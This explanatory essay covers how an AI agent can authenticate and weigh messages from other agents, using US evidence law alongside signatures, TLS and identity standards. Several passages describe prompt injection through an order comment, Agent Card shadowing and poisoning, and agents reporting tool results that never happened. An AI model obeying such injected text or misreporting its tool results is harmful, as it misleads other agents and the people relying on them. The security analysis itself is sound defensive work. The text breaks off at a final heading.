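# When an AI agent should treat another agent's message as authenticated evidence

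## What does a receiving agent have to decide about a message?

AI agents are programs in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, using other software. They increasingly get their facts from other agents. For example, a coding agent reports that the tests passed, or a customer-service agent reports that a manager approved a payment. The receiving agent has to decide how far to rely on such a message before acting. Courts have long had a similar problem, because judges and jurors decide cases on statements and documents about events they did not see. The rules of evidence that courts developed in response are an obvious place to look for guidance.

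Ghosh's *PCM* (2026), which proposes messages that carry their own evidence, gives an example in which agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A states that Alice approved refunds up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests (automated checks on the refund software) passed, and that A fetched the order from the shop's server. B has only A's word for all three statements, and if B accepts them when A is wrong, it will still pay the refund.

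### Why an agent's word is weak

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop of planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. The language model in an agent mostly reads and writes text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool ("run the tests", "fetch this page") and supplies the details. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the call and returns the result as text. The harness usually also writes the log of the run, which matters to anyone who wants to check the run later.

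Before A writes "the refund tests passed," a test program should have run, the harness should have turned its output into text, and the model should have read that text. Any of these steps can fail or never happen, the model can also misreport what it read, and B sees only the sentence.

One risk is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because the user's request, a tool's output and a fetched web page all reach the model as text, and models do not reliably keep instructions apart from data. For example, a dishonest customer could use the comment field of order 81 to instruct any agent reading it to tell the payments agent that Alice has approved the refund. A could then read the order and pass the claim along, even if A otherwise works correctly.

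Ghosh adds that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so even an uncompromised agent's self-report is weak evidence. A false claim that one agent accepts also becomes a premise for every agent downstream.

A downstream agent can be part of the same system as the sender. In a common arrangement, an agent called an orchestrator divides up a job, hands the parts to sub-agents and assembles what they return. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found this arrangement in coding tools but rarely elsewhere. Most firms had several agents but hadn't designed them to work together. Still, an orchestrator that reads "all tests pass" from its own sub-agent is in much the same position as B, even though one company runs both agents.

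### Four questions about one request

B's doubt about the refund breaks up into four questions:

1. Did A send this message?
2. Did anyone alter it on the way?
3. Are the statements in it true?
4. Has anyone with the authority to do so permitted this refund?

An agent can know who sent a message without knowing whether the text was changed. B may know for certain which server is at the other end of its connection, but an intermediary may have changed $120 to $720 in the request before it reached that server.

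A hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, helps to detect the change. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct a second text that matches. But a hash does not show who computed it. Anyone who can rewrite the message can also compute a hash for the new version, so B has to get the original hash by a route the attacker cannot tamper with.

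A program creates a digital signature from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the check succeeds, someone who held the secret key signed exactly those bytes. If the receiving agent knows whose key it is, the signature is strong evidence of who sent the message and that it wasn't altered.

It is no answer at all on truth. A valid signature under "the refund tests passed" shows that A's key signed that sentence, and A is the party whose sentence is in doubt. In Ghosh's words, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." An agent under the influence of an injected instruction produces signatures exactly as good as an honest agent's. (The converse holds too: an unsigned message from an unknown sender may be perfectly true. B just has no reason yet to think so.)

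A's statements can be true without giving B permission to pay the refund. Even if the tests passed and A did fetch the order, neither fact entitles A to $120 of the shop's money. The statement about Alice is different because it reports an event that, if it happened, may amount to permission. B therefore needs to know whether Alice approved anything, and whether what she approved covers this refund. That depends on whether she can approve refunds, whether she meant order 81 or order 18, whether the approval still holds, and whether A may use it. An approval can also be genuine while A's other statements are false, in which case B has permission to make a payment that may be a mistake.

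*SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), describes how older security designs check a program's identity and permissions once and then treat permission as a stand-in for trust. That is tolerable when the program does the same thing every time, but an agent's behaviour can change with the text it has just read. An agent with permission to read email might use it to summarise meeting notes or to pull out password-reset links. An agent's permissions are therefore a poor guide to whether what it says is right.

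### What the message formats leave to the receiver

Much of this traffic uses one of two formats. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another. As Shi and colleagues describe them, both start with discovery, in which one side reads a description of what the other can do. The requesting agent then sends its request and receives a result, which informs what it believes and does next.

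A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that the client gets a card describing the agent, an identifier for the task and the task's states, but cannot see the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This design is deliberate and sensible for companies that want their agents to cooperate without exposing how they work. It also means that B cannot inspect A to check whether any tests ran.

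Both formats can run over connections that identify the parties and protect the text in transit, but B has to make any other checks itself. Ghosh points out that neither format defines a way for a receiver to verify a statement about what the sender did without relying on the sender. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that version 1.0.1 of A2A also explicitly leaves undefined what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out this gap because it builds identity software meant to fill part of it, but the omission is consistent with the rest of the design.

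### How a US court sorts evidence

The *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee official print, 2025) govern what evidence US federal courts may consider. Evidence must be relevant, which means it must make some fact that matters to the case more or less probable than it would be without the evidence. A's statement about the tests easily meets this low standard. Relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule excludes it.

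A receiving agent has to decide whether to admit a message as evidence and, if so, how much weight to give it. In a jury trial, Rule 104 leaves the first decision to the judge and the second to the jury.

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether an item is admissible. This often depends on a fact, such as whether a clerk made an entry at the time of the event or a year later. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the judge must find such a fact more likely than not (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The judge may consider material that the jury could not see, because the evidence rules, apart from those on privilege (the protection of certain confidential communications), do not bind the court at this stage.

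Rule 104(b) covers evidence that matters only if some other fact is true. Berman's *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (2026) includes the drafters' 1972 example, in which a party offers a letter that purports to come from Y as an admission by Y. It counts as one only if Y wrote or authorised it. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that Y did, and the jury then decides the question itself. According to the Minnesota Legislature's commentary on the state's equivalent rule, the jury also decides what weight to give the original evidence.

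The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 104 Commentary* quotes McCormick's treatise on evidence to explain why a judge should screen evidence even if the jury is competent to weigh it. If jurors were told to disregard a disputed item unless they first found some fact, they would already have heard it, and the purpose of excluding it would probably fail.

This worry seems, if anything, more serious for language models. Once a model has read an injected instruction, telling it to ignore that instruction may or may not work. This suggests that ordinary code in B's harness should check the signature, and whatever else code can check, before the model sees the message. The model then weighs the messages that pass. Without this screen, the model has to read a message to decide whether to disregard it, like a judge ruling on evidence without a jury.

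Rule 104 may soon change. The judiciary published a draft in August 2026, and comments are open until February 15, 2027, according to a notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands. The draft would write the more-likely-than-not standard into Rule 104(a). It would also drop the special category in Rule 104(b) and apply one test to all questions of relevance, namely whether the trier of fact could reasonably find the item relevant. The committee relies on legal scholar Ronald Allen's 1992 argument that every item is relevant only given some further premise, so "conditional" relevance is not a distinct category. In the refund case, for example, "the tests passed" matters only if they were tests of this refund software, in the version now running. The change would have little practical effect on the letter from Y, since the committee's note, as Berman quotes it, equates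 the new standard with the old one.

Admissibility settles whether a jury may consider an item, and weight is how much the item counts once they do, which can be nothing. A judge who admits a letter therefore hasn't vouched for what it says. The rules committee reports that many courts confused the two by treating Rule 702's conditions for expert testimony as questions of weight for the jury, when they were conditions for admitting it. Rule-makers amended the rule in 2023 to make this clear. An agent can make the same mistake in either direction. It can take a valid signature as a reason to believe the content, when the signature only makes the message eligible for consideration. Or its model can treat a failed signature check as one consideration among many and let a persuasive explanation outweigh it.

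Authentication and hearsay are separate tests, and a document can pass one and fail the other. A party authenticates an item by showing that it is what the party says it is. The hearsay rule, which has many exceptions, excludes a statement made outside the current hearing when a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. If a neighbour signs a letter stating that a van ran a red light, and everyone agrees that the letter is the neighbour's, it passes authentication but is hearsay as proof that the light was red. A letter warning a garage that a car's brakes are faulty is not hearsay if a party offers it only to show that the garage had notice, because whether the brakes were faulty doesn't matter for that purpose. But the letter is still excluded if nobody can offer any support for its being genuine. A signed message in which A states that the tests passed resembles the neighbour's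 letter, because we know whose it is but still rely on an absent party for what happened.

### Earlier comparisons, and a different question

People working on AI safety drew on evidence law before agents were exchanging many messages. They were interested in debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a human judge. Courts also have people judge high-stakes arguments, and many of their exclusionary rules exist because fact-finders are fallible and some kinds of evidence mislead them more than they help. Developers might therefore train AI debaters not to use certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them. Rules that have served courts well may not be the best ones for finding the truth, because some serve other purposes. Lawyer-client privilege, for example, protects the relationship but keeps out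 relevant evidence. Most of the exclusions that matter for agents, including the one for hearsay, are meant to improve accuracy.

Several 2026 papers apply the vocabulary of hearsay to agents, but they use it differently. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) call a report "testimony" if it comes from a source that established the fact, and "hearsay" if it passed through at least one intermediary that did not. In *Hearsay*, a benchmark for checking agents' logs, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the word for a record that only its writer backs. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows mainly from the Islamic study of hadith, in which scholars grade the people who handed down a saying, and also cites the US rule on hearsay within hearsay.

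Jiao and colleagues count A's statement to B that it fetched the order as testimony, because A did the fetching. The statement becomes hearsay only if A tells a third agent and that agent tells B. Dai and colleagues count A's log of the same fetch as hearsay if only A's harness recorded it. The US definition depends on where someone made the statement and what a party wants to prove with it, so a first-hand report from outside the courtroom is hearsay just as a third-hand one is. However, the Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

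Most of the legal writing on agents deals with whether a court would admit an agent's log, which is a different question from what an agent should believe. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a trade-press tutorial from August 2026, covers whether logs can establish, months later and before a hostile examiner, what an agent did. It listed the first court order to directly test the authentication of an agent log as something still to watch for. The Advisory Committee has drafted a Rule 707, which would hold AI output to the reliability standards for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert. In May 2026 the committee put the draft on hold for further study.

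Unlike a court, B decides before the money moves, perhaps within seconds, and has no opposing lawyer to object that A's message is hearsay or that the signature belongs to someone else. A losing party can appeal a judgment, but a refund may be hard to recover once it is paid. However, B can look for more evidence by querying the shop's server for order 81, or by holding the payment and asking Alice, while jurors have to rely on what the parties present.

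## How can an agent tell who sent a message?

A party that offers an item as evidence in a US court must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a), as printed in the 2011 edition of the United States Code, requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. The judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could make that finding.

Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017), in *Authenticating Digital Evidence*, call the test for authenticating evidence a "mild standard". In their example, Jane sues for sex discrimination and offers a damning email from her supervisor, Bob. It came from Bob's work address on a day when he was at the office, discusses something he knew about, and ends with his name. Bob's lawyer might object that anyone could have used Bob's unlocked computer. The judge should admit the email anyway, because if the possibility of hacking were enough to exclude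 evidence, no digital evidence would be admitted. Bob might instead call five colleagues to testify that he was with them when the email was sent, in a meeting where nobody could use a phone. The judge would still admit the email as long as a jury could reasonably believe either side, and the jury would decide who wrote it.

B needs a higher standard than this because no one in Bob's role can dispute A's message before B pays. An attacker whose forgery fails can also try again a second later with almost no effort.

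The proponent's exact claim also matters. Courts and scholars have usually taken Rule 901 to require support for whatever facts make the item relevant. Johnson (2025) argues that the rule's text only requires proponents to support the claims they actually make about the item. Whichever reading is right, the distinction is useful to B. "This text arrived over a connection from A's server" is a much smaller claim than "A wrote this text", and B's harness should record only the smaller claim if that is all it has checked.

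### What courts accept

Rule 901(b) gives examples of sufficient evidence. One covers the output of a process or system, which suits logs better than messages. For a message, the simplest evidence is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as someone who watched the sender write it. Another kind is the message's distinctive characteristics, meaning its content, style and appearance, taken together with the circumstances. One example in the drafters' notes is a letter disclosing facts that the supposed writer in particular would know. Another is a letter that is evidently a reply to an earlier one whose origin the proponent has already shown.

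The notes' treatment of telephone calls applies well to agents. A caller doesn't prove who they are just by giving a name, but a witness can identify a business by having dialled its listed number and talked about its ordinary affairs. Similarly, a message that begins "this is agent A" is weak evidence that A sent it. B can get much stronger evidence by contacting A at an address it already had and asking whether A sent the request, because an attacker who can send messages to B usually can't receive the ones B sends to A.

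*Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Company*, a 2007 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, is a long guide to applying these routes to electronic evidence. The owners of a yacht wanted $36,000 for lightning damage to its hull, and an arbitrator had awarded $14,100. Whether the arbitrator could award less than the full sum depended on what the parties had agreed, and the evidence for that included emails between their lawyers. Both sides attached the emails to their motions without authenticating them. The magistrate judge, Paul Grimm (who also co-wrote the 2017 article), denied both motions and left the parties free to refile with proper evidence.

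Grimm then described evidence that could have authenticated the emails. A witness need not have seen the particular email, but must know how the organisation creates and keeps such records and describe this in some detail. The sender's address is evidence of who wrote an email, but it is not conclusive, since someone else may have used the account. Details that only the two correspondents knew also help, as does metadata, the information a computer keeps about who created or changed a file and when. However, an intruder at an unattended computer can leave the same metadata as its owner. Grimm cites *United States v. Siddiqui*, in which an appeals court accepted an email on circumstantial evidence alone. The email carried the defendant's work address and nickname and discussed matters he knew about, and witnesses testified that he had talked to them about the same things.

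Similar evidence failed in 2014, in *United States v. Vayner*. Prosecutors said that Aliaksandr Zhyltsou had forged a birth certificate and emailed it from a Gmail account with the unusual name "azmadeuz". Only one witness, an admitted fraudster called Timku, directly connected Zhyltsou with the account. To support his testimony, the prosecutors offered a printout of a profile on VK, a Russian social network. The profile had Zhyltsou's name and photograph, two workplaces that Timku had also mentioned, and the Skype name "Azmadeuz". The trial judge admitted the printout and the jury convicted Zhyltsou.

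In *United States v. Zhyltsou*, Livingston (2014) wrote for the appeals court that the judge should have excluded the page, and the court ordered a new trial. The page was plainly about Zhyltsou, but the prosecutors had no evidence that he had made it. Livingston compared it to a flyer found on the street with Zhyltsou's Skype address on it, which a court would not attribute to him without some sign that it came from him. A document's contents alone can authenticate it if they are obscure enough. But Timku knew the information on this page, others probably did too, and some of them may have had reasons to fake it. The federal agent who presented the page didn't know whether VK checked its users' identities at all.

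Two years later, in *United States v. Encarnacion-Lafontaine*, the same court accepted Facebook messages. The prosecutors had evidence that someone had used the accounts from internet addresses connected to computers near the defendant. This evidence came from outside the messages, and someone faking an account from elsewhere would have had trouble producing it.

### Why style and context are weak between agents

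Siddiqui's nickname and his knowledge of the subject counted against him because few other people were likely to have both. That reasoning mostly fails between agents. A language model can copy a writing style from a handful of messages. Often it doesn't need to, because A and the impostor run on the same commercial model and already write alike.

Contextual details are not much better evidence of who sent a message, though they might reassure a human clerk. If a message mentions order 81, the customer's name and last week's failed delivery, its sender could be any agent with access to the order, or anyone who has obtained the log of an earlier conversation. Other agents have also read most of what one agent knows about a job, so that knowledge is rarely obscure in Livingston's sense.

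Style and context are still useful as warnings. According to the drafters' notes to Rule 901, language patterns can count against authenticity as well as for it. B also has good reason to pause if A suddenly asks for ten times the usual amount.

Knowledge of a fact is also good proof of who sent a message if B makes up the fact. B can send a long random number to the address it has on file for A, and accept only a reply that contains the number and repeats the refund request. An impostor who can't read A's incoming messages has no practical way to guess the number, however well it writes.

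### What the technical methods tie to a key

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, includes insecure inter-agent communication in its 2026 top ten for agent applications. The category covers attackers who exploit agents' weak checks to intercept, forge, alter or replay messages. Agents taken over by injected instructions fall mainly under another category, agent goal hijacking. Most defences against forged messages rely on secret keys, but they differ in what they tie the key to.

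The most direct method is to sign the message. A's harness hashes the request, signs the hash with A's secret key, and attaches the signature and an identifier for the key. B's harness looks up the matching public key in a list it already trusts, hashes the text it received and checks the signature against that hash. This ties the key to the exact text. An attacker can still steal the key, or resend the same valid message so that B pays the $120 twice. If the message doesn't name its recipient, the attacker can also forward it to a different payments agent. The signed text should therefore include the recipient, the time and a number that A never reuses.

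Mutual TLS ties the key to a connection instead. TLS is the protocol that protects web traffic, and normally only the server has to prove its identity. In the mutual version, each side presents a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. Each side then signs a record of the connection's opening exchange with the matching secret key, which a thief who has copied only the certificate cannot do. However, connections often end at a company's gateway, which decrypts the request and passes it on, and anyone who controls the gateway can alter the request there. Mutual TLS also leaves B with nothing that would show a third party what A sent.

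Signatures on the web request itself can survive a gateway. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, defines them in RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*. The sender chooses which parts of the request to cover, adds a creation time, an expiry time and a nonce (a random value for one-time use), and signs the result. The receiver rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the public key that the request identifies. It rejects the request if it has already seen the nonce or if the time window has closed. Without the time window, the receiver would have to remember every nonce forever.

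It is easy to choose the wrong parts of a request to sign. The sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on system design, reproduces a sample header whose signature is valid for one hour and covers only the name of the site receiving the request and a header identifying the signer. That may be enough to let bots identify themselves to websites, which is apparently its purpose. On a refund request it would be dangerous, because an attacker who intercepted the request could change the amount and the signature would still verify. To prevent this, the sender has to sign a hash of the request's body as well, and B has to refuse requests whose signature doesn't cover that hash. The IETF describes the standard as a toolkit and warns that it does not make an application secure by itself.

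A2A has its own signature, which covers the Agent Card an agent uses to describe itself. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks on these cards. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address where clients send their work. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the client's model then reads. Before signing a card, its publisher puts the contents into a standard order and spacing. The client does the same with the card it fetched, so that both sides work on identical bytes, and then checks the signature. A2A recommends this check but does not require it.

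The signature ties a key to the card's contents, so the client can detect a changed address. However, the signature block may say where to find the public key, so an impostor can sign a fake card with its own key, point clients to that key, and pass the check. The client therefore has to decide separately whether it trusts the key's owner, a distinction Ghumare also draws. Even a card signed by a trusted publisher can contain an injected instruction if the instruction was there when the publisher signed it. In the refund example, B needs to know who A is, but clients read the card of the agent that will do the work, so A reads B's card and B learns nothing from it about A.

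All of these methods assume that A has a key. An administrator can install one on a server that runs for years, but not on each of a thousand agents that run for three minutes. Workload identity solves this by having the computing platform identify the programs it starts. In SPIFFE, a widely used set of standards, a service on the machine can check which program is requesting a certificate and which account it runs under. The service then issues a short-lived certificate with a name such as "shop/refund-agent". B checks the platform's signature on the certificate and then A's proof that it holds the certificate's key. This ties the key to the program the platform launched, but the program keeps its certificate even after reading an injected instruction. Anyone who takes over the platform can also obtain genuine certificates for fake agents.

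None of this shows who A is acting for. OAuth, the standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account with another, has an extension for this called Token Exchange (RFC 8693). A sends an authorisation server one token that represents the user and another that represents A. If the server's policy allows it, the server returns a new token that names the user as the subject and A as the actor. B usually checks the authorisation server's signature on this token rather than A's. If A hands the work to another agent, that agent can get a further token that names it as the current actor and A as an earlier one. Under the standard, receivers must ignore the earlier actors when they decide on access.

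Many such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If A's log contains the token, anyone who reads the log can pose as A until the token expires. Servers can prevent this by tying the token to a key that the agent must also prove it holds. Even then, a token that names Alice and A shows only that the server let A act for Alice in some respect, and Alice may not know about order 81.

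### From a valid signature to a believed statement

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, 1992) develops a logic for reasoning about who sent a message. The logic applies to principals, which are anything that can be the source of a statement, including people, programs and keys. Treating a key as a source is accurate because the receiving agent directly observes only that some key produced a valid signature.

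The logic has two main relations. "A says s" means that B may attribute the statement s to A, whether or not s is true. "K speaks for A" means that whenever K says something, B may conclude that A says it. One more assumption is needed to get from a statement to a fact, namely that A is trusted on s, so that if A says s, B may conclude s. In the refund example, let K be A's key and C the key of the company's certificate authority. B can then reason as follows about the tests:

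1. K says that the refund tests passed. (The signature on the message is valid.)
2. C says that K speaks for A. (The signature on A's certificate is valid.)
3. K speaks for A. (This follows from step 2 if B trusts C on which keys belong to which agents.)
4. A says that the refund tests passed. (This follows from steps 1 and 3.)
5. The refund tests passed. (This follows from step 4 only if B trusts A on test results.)

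Cryptography supports steps 1 and 2, but steps 3 and 5 depend on trust. Step 3 relies on the certificate authority, which exists to keep track of keys and which B's operator presumably chose with care. Step 5 relies on A's word about the test results, and B has no comparable reason to trust that. If B accepts step 5 because the signature was valid, it is assuming that A reports test results reliably, which nobody has examined.

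The derivation also shows which step each attack breaks. If someone steals A's key, step 3 becomes false, but B will go on believing it until someone revokes the certificate. If an injected instruction takes over A, only step 5 fails. Steps 1 to 4 remain correct, and A really did say that the tests passed.

After checking the signature on A's message, B can conclude that A says that Alice says that refunds up to $200 on order 81 are fine. Under the logic, B can't conclude that Alice says this unless B trusts A to report what she says. A statement signed with Alice's own key is better. If that key speaks for Alice, B can conclude that Alice says it, whether or not A is reliable.

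B must still establish whether Alice is trusted on refunds, which means whether she has the authority to approve them. If the shop has given her authority over refunds up to $200, her approval makes the refund permitted, and nobody has to investigate whether she was right. By contrast, A's report that the tests passed has no effect on whether they did, so whether to trust A on that depends on how often A's reports are correct. The logic treats both kinds of trust alike, so B's operator has to distinguish them. Either kind can be limited to particular subjects. B can trust the shop's server on what order 81 contains and the test server on test results without trusting either on refunds.

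### Which agent does the key belong to?

The derivation treats "A" as a single thing, but an agent combines an operator, a model, a prompt and a running instance, and any of these can change without the others. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that standards writers have not always distinguished software from a particular running copy of it. She gives the example of an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task, and asks what a service dealing with the subagent needs to know.

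Which identity B needs depends on what B will use it for. To recover a wrongly paid refund, B's company needs to know A's operator. To judge whether A's reports are reliable, B needs to know the model version and the prompt. Suppose A's reports have been accurate for six months, and then the operator switches to a cheaper model. A's key still works, but the accurate reports came from a different model. Or suppose a hundred copies of A are running and one of them has read a poisoned comment on order 81. B would want to reject messages from that copy alone. It can do so only if each copy has its own key or identifier, and even then the credential won't show which copy read the comment.

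An operator could put the model version and a hash of the prompt into the certificate, which would let B notice if either changed. But B would have to trust the operator to report them honestly, unless another party had checked what was running.

Standards for these questions are still at an early stage. Flanagan describes the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in late 2026, where the OAuth and workload identity groups held a joint session and discussed what OAuth's client identifiers actually identify. Another session covered tracing delegation between agents, in a format the IETF uses to explore a topic before deciding whether to form a working group. An earlier draft, IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), states that A2A implementations lack cryptographic verification of agent identity. It proposes a card on which an issuer signs facts about an agent, and the agent reveals only those the other side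 needs. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one was due to expire on September 1, 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not made much more progress. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents and asked for comments. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on NIST's blog that August, argued in general terms that agents need a strong identity foundation.

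Flanagan worries that identifiers reliable enough to hold agents accountable would also let companies link everything one person's agents do. An agent booking a flight might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the person's employer doesn't know about. She points out that a service can often check whether an agent is allowed to do something without learning who gave it that authority. B, for instance, has to check that A is allowed to request refunds for the shop, but it may not need to identify the employee who set A to work.

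## Which agent messages would the hearsay rule catch?

A's report that the refund tests passed can carry a valid signature and still be false. If a human colleague had sent the same report, a US court would normally exclude it as proof that the tests passed, though it might admit it for another purpose. US courts have held that the hearsay rule does not apply to machine-produced reports. Even if the rule does not apply to A's message, that gives B no reason to believe it.

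### What the rule excludes, and why

Rule 801, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), sets three conditions for hearsay. A person must have made a statement, meaning words or conduct the person intended as an assertion. The person must have made it other than while testifying at the current hearing. A party must offer it to prove that what it asserts is true. A court excludes a statement that meets all three conditions unless the rules make an exception.

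The condition about intention leaves out most conduct. A witness who points at a suspect in a line-up is asserting something, but people who put up umbrellas don't usually mean to tell anyone that it is raining, even though a passer-by can infer it. The drafters accepted that such inferences can go wrong, but thought people less likely to fabricate conduct than words. B can sometimes use the same kind of evidence. If A is supposed to release software only after a pass, and the release server shows that A released the new refund software, B has some evidence of a pass that doesn't come from A's message.

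The drafters' notes explain the rule by the ways testimony goes wrong. The neighbour who wrote that a van ran a red light may have misread the signal (perception), confused two days (memory), or written "ran the light" about a van that crossed on amber (wording, which the notes call "narration"). The neighbour may also be lying. Lawyers often count sincerity as a fourth danger, although the drafters thought it was an aspect of the other three.

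The neighbour who only sends a letter doesn't have to take an oath, speak in front of the jury or answer the other side's questions, as a witness in court would. The drafters considered cross-examination the most important of these safeguards, though they called confidence in it a "belief, or perhaps hope".

Laurence Tribe's article "Triangulating Hearsay" (1974) sorts the four dangers into two steps of a juror's reasoning. The juror first uses the neighbour's words to infer what the neighbour believed, and this inference can be wrong if the neighbour was insincere or unclear. The juror then uses that belief to infer what the van did, which can be wrong if the neighbour misperceived or misremembered the event. If the juror can reach the conclusion without relying on the neighbour's beliefs, there is no hearsay problem. Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) quotes Tribe's description of this reasoning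 as a "trip" into the speaker's head.

The drafters wrote that much hearsay, though given without the three safeguards, may be better than evidence given with them, and that nobody proposed excluding all of it. They considered letting judges weigh each item of hearsay individually, but decided this would make rulings too unpredictable. Unpredictability matters less to B's operator, because B can look for more evidence when A's message is not enough. The list of hearsay's dangers is therefore more useful to B than the rule excluding it.

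### One message, several uses

The notes give the example of a car dealer who lost a franchise and alleged that the manufacturer had cancelled it as punishment for not using an affiliated finance company. The manufacturer offered customers' letters of complaint to show that it had a different reason. The customers might have been wrong about the dealer, but the letters could still explain the cancellation.

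A statement can also serve as notice, like the warning to the garage about faulty brakes. Other words are themselves the act that matters. Someone who writes "I will sell you 50 boxes for $400" has made an offer, and a court doesn't have to ask whether the sentence is true to find that there was one. (Words that grant permission can work in this way too, if the right person says them.)

The same distinctions apply to messages between agents. The table sorts eight messages by how B might use them, treating each as if a person had sent it.

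| Message | A use that does not depend on its truth | A use that does |
|---|---|---|
| "The refund tests passed" | Showing that A claimed a pass, if a log later contradicts it | Concluding that the tests passed |
| Raw tool output: "41 passed, 0 failed" | Showing that the test program printed a result | Concluding that 41 tests passed |
| Error notice: "The payment server timed out" | Prompting B to check the server | Concluding that no money moved |
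| Task request: "Refund $120 on order 81" | Establishing what A asked for | Concluding that the customer is owed $120 |
| "A customer says this charger overheats" | Prompting the shop to inspect the charger | Concluding that the charger is faulty |
| "We offer 50 boxes at $8 each" | Establishing that A made an offer | Concluding that the boxes exist |
| "Alice approved this refund" | Telling B whom to ask | Concluding that Alice approved it |
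| "I am still working on the order" | Showing that A is running | Concluding that A is making progress |

B can often sort a message by asking whether its own next action would still make sense if the message were false. If an error notice is false, checking the payment server wastes a second, while sending the money again could pay the customer twice.

Requests assert nothing outright, but they still take facts for granted. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, use the request "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which assumes that exactly one reservation matches. They propose that an agent should act only if, for each such assumption, the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. When B obeys a request, it can therefore be relying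 on the truth of something nobody wrote down.

### Why courts treat machines differently

A magistrate judge convicted Dwonne Washington of driving under the influence after three technicians put his blood through a gas chromatograph, a machine that separates a sample into its chemical components. The machine and its computer printed about 20 pages of data. The laboratory's director, who had neither seen the blood nor run the tests, read the data and testified that the blood contained alcohol and the drug PCP. Washington argued that the results were the technicians' hearsay and that he had a constitutional right to question them.

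In *United States v. Washington* (2007), two of the three Fourth Circuit judges held that a chromatograph's printout indicating PCP in a blood sample was not hearsay. The technicians had never stated that the blood contained PCP, and if asked, they could only have pointed to the printout. The claim came only from the machine, and under Rule 801 only a person can make a statement. The majority contrasted the chromatograph with a typewriter or a telephone, which passes on what its user wants to communicate.

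The majority treated the machine's reliability as a matter of authentication. If challenged, the prosecution would have to show that the machine worked, that someone had calibrated it correctly and that the blood was Washington's. The dissenting judge would have attributed the results to the technicians, because the machine had produced them with the technicians' help and input.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) shows that whether an exhibit is hearsay can depend on how it was made. Border agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado at night near the Mexican border, and he said he was still on the Mexican side. One agent testified that she had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a GPS device. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a tack north of the border, labelled with those coordinates. No witness explained how the tack got there.

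The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack, so they concluded that the program had placed it. A person had typed the numbers, but the program had calculated their position on the map, so the tack was not a person's statement and therefore not hearsay. If someone had placed and labelled the tack by hand, the court wrote, it would have been "classic hearsay". The defendant could have objected to authentication on the grounds of malfunction or tampering, but he did not.

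Roth agrees that machine output is not hearsay, but not that this makes it safe to rely on. When a party offers a machine's output for its truth, the fact-finder depends on the machine's credibility much as it would depend on a witness's. Roth describes three "black box dangers", which roughly correspond to the human ones:

- **Falsehood by design.** Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during tests. A machine can also learn to mislead without anyone intending it. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress information that led other robots to it.
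- **Inarticulateness.** An eyewitness who is "damn sure" may mean 80% sure, while the jury hears 99%. A diagnostic program that outputs "most likely" leaves the same gap. A thermometer in front of an air duct can be accurate about the air around it and misleading about the room.
- **Analytical error.** The program may contain a bug, or an operator may feed it the wrong thing. A breath test can mistake alcohol left in the mouth for alcohol from the lungs.

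Roth argues that courts should not treat the programmer as the real speaker and apply the hearsay rule to the programmer, because someone who designs a machine to observe events has not observed them. A professor's training similarly shapes an expert witness's opinions, but courts don't make the professor testify. Roth also argues for testing a machine's credibility even if machines cannot think or intend to lie, because the purpose of the testing is to reach accurate decisions and a machine can mislead a jury without intending to.

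Roth nevertheless opposes extending the hearsay rule to machines. Two of the rule's safeguards, the oath and physical presence, make little sense for machines, and courts turned to machine evidence partly because human witnesses are so fallible. Roth would instead let the opposing party test the machine with different inputs before trial and challenge it at trial with any inconsistent results. Roth suggests that courts might require corroboration for risky machines. Welton (2024) similarly argues that defendants can meaningfully confront a machine if the procedure suits that kind of machine.

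### On which side does a language model's narration fall?

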